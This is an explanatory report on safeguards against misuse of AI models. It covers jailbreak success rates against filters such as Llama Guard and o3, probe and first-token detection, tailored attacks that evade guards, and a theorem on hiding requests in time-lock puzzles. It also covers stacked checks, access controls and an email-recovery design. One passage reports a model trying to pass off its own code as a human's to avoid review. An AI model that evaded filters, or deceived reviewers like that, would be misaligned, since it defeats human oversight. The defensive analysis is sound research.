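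The reasoning takes time and computing power. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard have 21 billion and 117 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the smaller one responds faster, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card. Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety* reports that the models may not always outperform conventional classifiers.

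Researchers usually test jailbreaks on models without filters, although many deployed models have them. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published attacks on seven models with six filters. All but one of the filters read both the request and the reply. The table gives some of the GPT-4o results for two of the filters, Llama Guard and OpenAI's o3, which is a general reasoning model with no extra training for filtering.

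| Attack on GPT-4o | Succeeded with no filter | Missed by Llama Guard | Missed by o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewords the request | 54% | 48% | 4% |
| The request arrives in pieces | 36% | 17% | 3% |
| A coding task hides the request | 71% | 13% | 2% |
| The conversation escalates gradually | 43% | 4% | 1% |

A filter missed an attack if it flagged neither the request nor the reply. The last two columns include attacks that GPT-4o refused, so they are upper limits on how many attacks would have succeeded with the filter in place.

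On plain requests, the two filters were much closer. Llama Guard caught 96 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6 per cent of harmless ones on similar topics, while o3 caught 99 per cent and wrongly flagged 14 per cent. Llama Guard could evidently recognise a harmful request, but it often missed one that had been reworded. The o3 filter handled rewording better but was far slower. It took about seven seconds per sample and cost about one US cent, whereas Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds.

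Checking the reply partly made up for the difference in understanding between the checker and the model. Llama Guard flagged only 39 per cent of the requests hidden in coding tasks but 85 per cent of GPT-4o's replies to them, presumably because the replies stated the harmful content more openly.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tried. That is a weak claim, because one of the six filters, Meta's Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless request. The results for o3 are better evidence that a capable separate checker can stop known jailbreaks. But the attackers had mostly designed those jailbreaks to beat a model without a filter, and Xin and colleagues did not have the budget for many repeated tries. Attackers who know about a filter can also adapt to it in simple ways, such as surrounding a harmful passage with harmless text, which got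 past Llama Guard 3 in Chu's translation test.

### Reading the answering model's own signals

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It takes little compute and can use whatever information those states hold. It gives an attacker no written verdict to influence, but an attacker can still change the hidden states. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe on Vicuna that caught 89 per cent of plain harmful requests but none of the 100 requests that an automated attack had reworded to get past it. On Llama 2, a similar probe caught 49 per cent of the reworded requests. A separate guard model caught 96 per cent on both models, but the comparison favours the guard because it was slow to run, so the attack could check far fewer candidate wordings against it than against the probe.

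Lee, Yang and colleagues use a signal that is easier to obtain. Their method, LADE, which they present in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), reads the probabilities that the answering model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply. After a harmful request, "Sorry" tends to become more likely, but so do many tokens that have no obvious connection with refusing. To find them, the researchers compared each token's average probability after harmful requests, $\mu_h(v)$, with its average after harmless ones, $\mu_b(v)$, and kept the 500 tokens with the largest gap

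$$\Delta(v)=|\mu_h(v)-\mu_b(v)|.$$

For a new request, the software looks up the probabilities of those 500 tokens and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives a point in a 500-dimensional space. It measures the average distance from that point to the five nearest points from a collection of known harmful requests. If the average is below a threshold, the software blocks the request before the model writes anything.

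On Llama 3 8B, LADE averaged 96.9 per cent accuracy across ten test sets, compared with 94.7 per cent for the best guard model, WildGuard. LADE took 34 milliseconds per request, and WildGuard took 553. The small lead in accuracy may not hold elsewhere, because Lee and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on their benchmarks. In a test across six models, slightly stricter or looser thresholds lowered accuracy from about 97 to about 94 per cent.

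Lee and colleagues then gave an attacker full access to the answering model and to each checker. For 50 harmful prompts, the attacker searched for a string of characters that would both start a harmful reply and get past the checker. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each checker still flagged.

| Checker | Ordinary string attack | Attack tailored to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
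| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's better result to its use of the answering model's own output. An attacker has to change the first-token probabilities to get a harmful reply, and LADE reads those same probabilities, so getting the reply interferes with avoiding detection. The attacker can pursue these two aims more independently against a separate guard model. If this explanation is right, a separate checker's different training helps against jailbreaks written for the answering model but offers little protection from an attacker who can also study the checker.

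LADE still missed more than half of the prompts, and its average over four answering models was 42 per cent. Lee and colleagues say they tried only one attack of this kind and cannot claim robustness to others. Their figures also count prompts that got past the checker, whether or not the model then gave a harmful answer. Full access is realistic for these four guard models, because anyone can download them to practise on. A guard model the developer keeps private would be harder to attack this way.

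Adding examples of successful evasions to LADE's collection of harmful requests helped somewhat. When the attacker tailored a new attack to the expanded collection, LADE flagged 48 per cent of the prompts, while the original version flagged 24 per cent in the same test. In a separate test, the added examples raised the false alarm rate from 2.2 to 5.4 per cent.

The method also depends heavily on the answering model. On Gemma 7B, one readable jailbreak drew harmful replies to 42 of 50 requests without LADE and 41 with it. On Mistral 7B, LADE blocked 82 of 500 ordinary, harmless instructions, but it would have blocked only one of them on Llama 3. LADE also needs a model with safety training. Its accuracy was 94 per cent on the chat version of Gemma 7B and 68 per cent on the base version. Llorente-Saguer had found a strong signal of harmfulness inside base models too, so safety training may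 be what makes that signal visible in the first token.

A developer doesn't need the model's weights to use LADE. The 20 most likely first tokens, which some commercial services disclose, led to the same decision as the full list on 6,998 of 6,999 requests. But LADE doesn't take a written policy as input. If a developer forbids something that the model was never trained to refuse, such as financial advice, the first token may give no sign of a violation.

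### The argument for judgement inside the model

If the answering model can decode a message that a faster filter cannot, an attacker could hide a harmful request in that message. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem based on this idea for filters that are much faster than the model they protect.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time to solve but that its maker can solve quickly. In the standard version, the maker multiplies two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, to get $n$, and picks a random number $r$. The solution is

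$$s=r^{2^t} \bmod n.$$

The best known method for anyone without the primes is to square $r$, square the result, and so on, $t$ times in a row. More computers do not help, because each step needs the result of the last. The maker knows the primes and can replace the enormous exponent with a much smaller one,

$$e=2^t \bmod (p-1)(q-1),$$

and then calculate $r^e \bmod n$. If $n$ has 2,048 binary digits and $t$ is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs a billion.

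The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. A language model makes random choices when it writes. Encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it to make those choices and produce a prompt that reads like an innocent one. The answering model in the proof recovers the encrypted text, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request, and carries it out. A filter that runs for much less time cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

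The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when classifying a prompt. Under these assumptions, for any source of such prompts, someone could build a model that no fast filter can protect. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses that first looked artificial have later led to real attacks, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

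A second theorem covers filters that read the answer, including those that run for longer than the model. Here the harm depends on a puzzle that the filter cannot solve in a reasonable time. Ball and colleagues compare this to a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers, a harm that is hard to see by reading the plan.

From these results, they argue that a developer cannot make a model safe by relying on a separate filter, and that judgement has to be part of the system that does the reasoning. If the filter is weaker than the model, it may be unable to interpret some harmful requests. If it is as strong as the model, the developer has to make the filter itself safe, and could then use it to answer requests instead of the untrusted model.

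This is a good argument against relying on a filter as a guarantee, but it is little evidence of how well filters work in practice. The theorem does not give a miss rate for Llama Guard or show that any existing model can decode such prompts. The closest everyday cases are requests in rare languages or unusual notation, which a developer can partly address with a more capable checker. A filter that stops most attacks is still worth having, even if a determined cryptographer could defeat it.

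The theorem also does not show that judgement inside the model would succeed. Such judgement fails in the recognition–action gap, where the model recognises the harm and answers anyway. Most developers trust their model with the great majority of requests and want help with the rest, so running the same model a second time as a checker can make sense. The first theorem does not rule out such a check, because the checker is as powerful as the answering model. One of that theorem's assumptions also does not hold for a probe, because a probe reads the model's hidden states, which might contain the decoded request. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on Vicuna show that a probe can fail even with this access.

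### When two checks miss the same requests

A developer can use more than one kind of checker. The usual case for doing so is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as stacking safety techniques that are each meant to be sufficient alone. How much a second check adds depends on what it does with the requests that the first one missed:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\Pr(\text{first misses})\times\Pr(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed}).$$

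Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, the second also misses 10 per cent of what the first missed, so $0.10\times0.10=1$ per cent get past both. If the second instead misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, $0.10\times0.60=6$ per cent get past both. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, that is 600 instead of 100, even though each check still misses only 10 per cent on its own.

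In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often two models miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. A Claude Haiku model and a Claude Opus model each missed 10.5 per cent of 560 dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the actions would have got past both models. In fact 5.2 per cent did, so each model missed about half of the actions the other missed.

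To compare combinations, Yang calculated how many independent checks each one was worth. If $P$ is the share that all the checks miss and $g$ is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, this number is

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

The two Claude models were worth 1.32 independent checks, and the hypothetical pair that misses 6 per cent together would be worth 1.22. Combining models from different companies helped only a little. With referrals to a human counted as misses, pairs of Claude models were worth 1.22 to 1.32 checks, pairs with GPT-5.5 1.34 to 1.44, and pairs with a DeepSeek model 1.26 to 1.34. Four models together were worth only 1.65.

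By contrast, one model and a set of 174 fixed text-matching rules were worth 1.86 to 2.09 checks. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions and the Opus model missed 10.5 per cent, but together they missed only 1.3 per cent. The rules failed for different reasons from the model, but they generalised poorly, missing 53 per cent on a set of cloud-computing tasks they had not been written for. Yang did not include an attacker who adapts, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

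Yang's results show that a checker's accuracy is a poor guide to what it will add to another checker. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three models had missed. A developer choosing a second checker should therefore test it on the first one's misses.

Language models may share errors because they learn from similar text, or because some cases are hard for any reader. Yang could not separate the two causes, and estimated that difficulty explained 32 to 62 per cent of the excess shared misses, depending on the method. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that their similarity goes beyond finding the same questions hard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time,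 compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so their 60 per cent differs from the one in the calculation above, which is how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. Their result matters more directly when one model grades another's answers, because a grader that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct. They found that models used as graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company.

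A probe and a separate classifier may overlap less in their mistakes than two separate classifiers do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that, on jailbreak attempts, the errors of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and an external classifier were more independent than those of two external classifiers.

Adding more safeguards can also help surprisingly little. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined six safeguards on Vicuna, including two probes but no guard model. From the safeguards' separate results, they would have expected attacks to succeed on 47 per cent of harmful requests. Attacks actually succeeded on 57 per cent, only slightly below the 65 per cent for the best of the six alone. Adding a guard model reduced this to 2 per cent, but the rate with the guard model alone was 3 per cent. The full stack refused 83 per cent of harmless requests on similar topics, compared with 26 per cent for the guard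 model alone.

A second text-only checker also cannot help when the thief and the owner of the email account send the same words. If both checkers let the owner through, they will also let the thief through.

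## Which controls do not depend on a reading of the text?

An independent control is a safeguard that can still hold when the model's verdict is wrong, because it relies on something an attacker cannot type into the conversation, such as a physical key, a count of earlier attempts or another person's consent. To find out which controls are independent, a developer can assume that the model approves every request and ask what an attacker still could not do.

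### Permissions

The software around an AI agent determines which tools the agent can use, on whose data and with which credentials. If a user's account has no right to reset other people's passwords, a call to the reset tool fails even if an attacker persuades the model to make it. The false claims of authority that often worked in the Talos logs have no effect here, because the software checks the account's rights in a record that nobody can edit from the conversation.

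OpenAI grants access to its cybersecurity models by organisation and project, so the wording of a prompt does not affect who can use them. After OpenAI approves an organisation, one of the organisation's owners must turn on access for a named project. OpenAI tells developers that owning the project is not enough to change this setting, and that selecting a restricted model does not grant access to it.

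Permissions take work to set up, and they fail if somebody steals the credentials or a developer gives an agent broader rights than its job requires. They also restrict only tool calls and other actions, so they cannot block an answer that is itself harmful, such as a set of break-in instructions.

### Verified identity

Identity checks can provide information missing from the text when honest and malicious users send the same words. Anthropic classes penetration testing and writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) as "high-risk dual use", and explains that legitimate and harmful cases differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. It intends Fable 5's classifiers to block such work for everyone until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

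OpenAI started verifying individual security workers in February 2026. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest tiers. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals have to pass a government ID check and sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone won't give a criminal a tester's access. Anthropic runs similar programmes for security teams and life scientists, described on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

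An identity check establishes who somebody is, which is only indirect evidence of what they intend, so OpenAI keeps some blocks in place even for approved users. The check can also go wrong, as when OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, withdrew access from the affected accounts and asked those users to apply again.

Without an identity check, a provider may have to block all users in order to exclude some. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

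### Limits on attempts and action on accounts

A limit on attempts gives an attacker fewer chances to exploit the checker's mistakes, without changing the checker itself. Suppose an attacker needs $N$ tries on average to get past a checker, and the software closes an account after $k$ flagged tries. The attacker then needs roughly $N/k$ accounts. In the final test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. If accounts closed after 20 tries, an attack with the same success rate would need about 10,000 accounts.

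That estimate favours the defender, because attackers learn from their failures and can practise on downloaded models, where nobody counts their attempts. They can also open many accounts, so Anthropic tries to block fraudulent sign-ups as well as warning or banning users who break its rules. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded that spammers could use it and added a way to disable it for accounts that show signs of misuse.

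OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra can also refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. This makes a false alarm more harmful, because one mistaken flag can affect all of a security tester's later work. With an earlier model, restricted users could regain access by verifying their identity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page says this may not suit everyone and describes a plan to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts in most cases.

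### Monitoring across conversations

Monitoring is only partly independent, because much of it still involves a model reading text. To spot misuse of its computer tool, Anthropic has a model summarise individual interactions, then analyse the summaries for signs of a problem across the whole account. This can reveal a project that an attacker has split into harmless-looking pieces. But summarising can also lose important details, like the warnings that disappeared from the shortened notes in Hu's study.

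Other signals don't depend on what a user has written. Anthropic looks for unusual spikes in an account's activity and compares its own records with outside reports of attacks. It also checks uploaded images against a database of digital fingerprints of known child abuse material.

Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, though it can interrupt a long task. OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra can stop potentially unauthorised activity. It monitors all of the model's tool use for customers and says this takes significant computing power.

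### Human approval

Software can hold a payment, a deletion or a password reset until a person approves it. This catches mistakes that every automated check has missed, but the user has to wait, and people who see dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them.

The approver also needs the right facts. In the spa errand, the colleague would have no reason to object if the screen showed only the client's name and the session time. The screen would also have to show the pregnancy and the tub's temperature, taken from the original records and not from the agent's summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a case in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A developer can prevent this by having the software record who wrote the code.

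Who gives the approval also matters. For an email account, it should be the owner, using a phone or address they registered before the request.

### Withholding a capability

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of vetted partners. It offers Fable 5 to everyone, but with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. In a test of writing working exploits for known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 per cent, so passing these requests to Opus 4.8 removes most of this ability.

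However, the switch happens only if a classifier flags the conversation. When Anthropic tested attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The stronger model responded throughout the other three runs and in the early turns of the flagged ones. Restricting access by account avoids this gap, because an ordinary user cannot reach Mythos 5 whatever they write.

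Anthropic judged that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could still have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the model's weights.

Other developers also restrict their models' most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection, and sets out how to detect and respond to them. Like Fable 5's biology filter, these restrictions hinder professionals who need the restricted abilities.

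### Combining checks on the text

These controls do little about an ordinary written answer, so developers still need checks on the text. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested how well such checks work together. They started with 19 published attacks and selected five that worked well on undefended models. They combined 15 defences at three points: guards that block requests, changes to the prompt, and guards that block replies. Each attack had a fixed limit of 5 to 80 queries per harmful goal, and a single success counted as a failure of the defence.

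The table shows their three recommended combinations on two fairly recent small models. False alarms are the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the system rejected. Without a defence, neither model rejected any of these prompts.

| Combination | Successful attacks removed, GPT-5.4 mini | Successful attacks removed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request guards | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% on both | None |
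| Two request guards and two reply guards | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% | 0.48 seconds |
| As above, plus a prompt change and a third reply guard | 100% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% | 2.16 seconds |

Luo and Han measured the delays on a different model, Llama 3 8B. The smallest combination looks good for many uses, since it removed most attacks with few false alarms and no added delay. The larger ones produced about six times as many false alarms. They gained only two points on GPT-5.4 mini before the final additions, but 11 on Gemini.

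Their results on two older models show some overlap between the checks. The pair of request guards in the larger combinations left 17.7 per cent of successful attacks, and the pair of reply guards left 16.3 per cent. Independent errors would have left about

$$0.177\times0.163\approx 2.9\%,$$

but the four guards together left 5.4 per cent.

The attacks were also fairly mild. They used single messages, and Luo and Han chose them for their success against undefended models, so none was aimed at the guards. Luo and Han mostly avoided the strongest proprietary models, partly because attacks on those almost never worked in early trials, and partly because companies may tighten the filters on accounts with repeated violations, which would make results differ between runs. Account-level controls are supposed to tighten filters on attackers in this way.

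Anthropic's researchers tested a different combination against human attackers. In the final design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on the answering model monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a separate classifier. The software bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers looked for one strategy that would work on eight forbidden questions, and the researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five.

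| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and clear, but the security ranking is much less certain because the four rates come from only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. A single discovery in 198,000 attempts could reflect a true rate as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is worse than the first system's measured rate. Expert testers outside the main programme also found strategies that beat the third system on all the questions, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

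Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the refusal rate means that the final system wrongly blocks at most about 5 in 10,000 harmless requests. Most of those requests probably come from scientists, because the system screens for a few scientific subjects and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Two methods of scattering a request through a longer text and disguising the reply cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent with one method and 49.0 per cent with the other, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may get a much worse answer.

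### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards use the same arrangement of a probe and a classifier. Anthropic expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be unbeatable. It plans to update them quickly if a method that unlocks most harmful tasks becomes public.

The test results broadly fit that aim. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates at around 1,000 hours of work, and produced two narrow jailbreaks and no general one. But the contestants were attacking a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. They had no programming access for automated attacks and could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, completed 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57 per cent on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

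AISI's testers did better, and within hours had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. About two days later, they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one.

That difference matters because serious attacks usually take many steps. OpenAI also relies on this, placing barriers along the whole path to severe harm. If an attack has ten steps and each gets past the safeguards 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds on the first run is only $0.8^{10}\approx 11$ per cent. An attacker who can keep retrying a blocked step will eventually finish, so the benefit depends on limiting attempts or on somebody noticing the account.

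Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they allow, which a miss rate doesn't measure. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a draft scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to discover. The total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

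A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be harmless now that every scanner detects it. Attempt limits and account bans should also lower a jailbreak's severity, because they make it harder to turn a known technique into an attack.

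### A design for the email account

Suppose the email provider runs the assistant and gives it a tool that starts account recovery. The self-check reads each request and draft reply in a fresh context and decides only what the assistant may write. It allows directions to the recovery page and explanations of backup codes, and it blocks instructions for getting past someone's login. The check does not need to identify who is asking, because everyone gets the same advice.

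The software decides who gets into the account. The recovery tool accepts an account name and ignores everything else in the conversation. It then asks for a backup code or a six-digit code sent to a phone that the owner registered earlier. After five wrong codes, it stops recovery for a day. Five different guesses have a chance of

$$\frac{5}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

of including the right code. A thief who tried this on 200,000 accounts could expect about one success, so the software also limits attempts from the same source across all accounts.

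A correct code starts a 48-hour wait, and the software notifies every device already signed in so the owner can cancel. OpenAI imposes the same wait when users of its high-security accounts recover access with a saved key. Its support staff cannot bypass the protection, which is sensible because a thief can persuade either a person or a model.

Before the authorised tester begins, the client's administrator registers the tester's identity, the accounts in scope and the dates of the work. A second administrator approves the first reset.

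| Person asking | What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner with the phone or a backup code | Valid code | Regains access after 48 hours |
| Owner with neither | No valid code | Stays locked out |
| Authorised tester | Account and date within the registered scope | Can reset the listed accounts only |
| Thief without the phone or a backup code | No valid code | Gets only the public recovery advice |
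| Thief with the owner's unlocked phone | Valid code | Gets in unless the owner cancels in time |

Let $R$ be the share of thieves' requests that the self-check approves, and $s$ the chance that an approved thief passes the software's test. A thief then gets in through the tool with probability $R\times s$, which is at most $s$ even if the self-check approves every request. Written break-in instructions have no second test, so a thief gets them with probability $R$.

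The software, not the model, keeps the log. It records each verdict and the policy version behind it, calls to the recovery tool, the kind of proof offered, the number of failed codes and the name of anyone who gave approval. It does not record the codes themselves, and it keeps full conversations only if the check flagged them, and only for a fixed period. If a thief gets in, investigators can use the log to see which control failed.

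The hardest remaining case is a thief with somebody's phone, because the phone serves as proof of identity. A longer wait would give the owner more time to cancel, but it would also lock legitimate owners out for longer. A dishonest administrator could register a false scope. The self-check could also miss a reply that explains how to break into an account with a different provider, whose recovery system this design does not protect.

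### Privacy, exclusion and open models

Identity checks and monitoring require companies to know more about their users. OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models for customers whose data it has agreed not to keep, because it cannot see how they use the models. A security firm with a duty of confidentiality might therefore have to choose between protecting its clients' data and using these models.

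Formal access rules also exclude honest people. OpenAI's programme is unavailable in some regions and closed to anyone under 18. If someone fails verification, OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn the decision or explain the checks behind it. Allowing appeals to a person would correct some of these mistakes, but impostors could also use an appeal to talk their way in. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements, so an independent scientist with the same skills and intentions as their researchers may have no way to qualify.

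An AI company's controls do not apply to someone who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, on their own computer. Access to the weights makes it possible to remove most safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the company has no account to close or log to read. Its identity checks and attempt limits are therefore most useful against misuse that requires abilities open models lack, and breaking into an email account probably does not. The email provider's own controls still apply, so even a thief with perfect instructions from an open model needs the code from the owner's phone.
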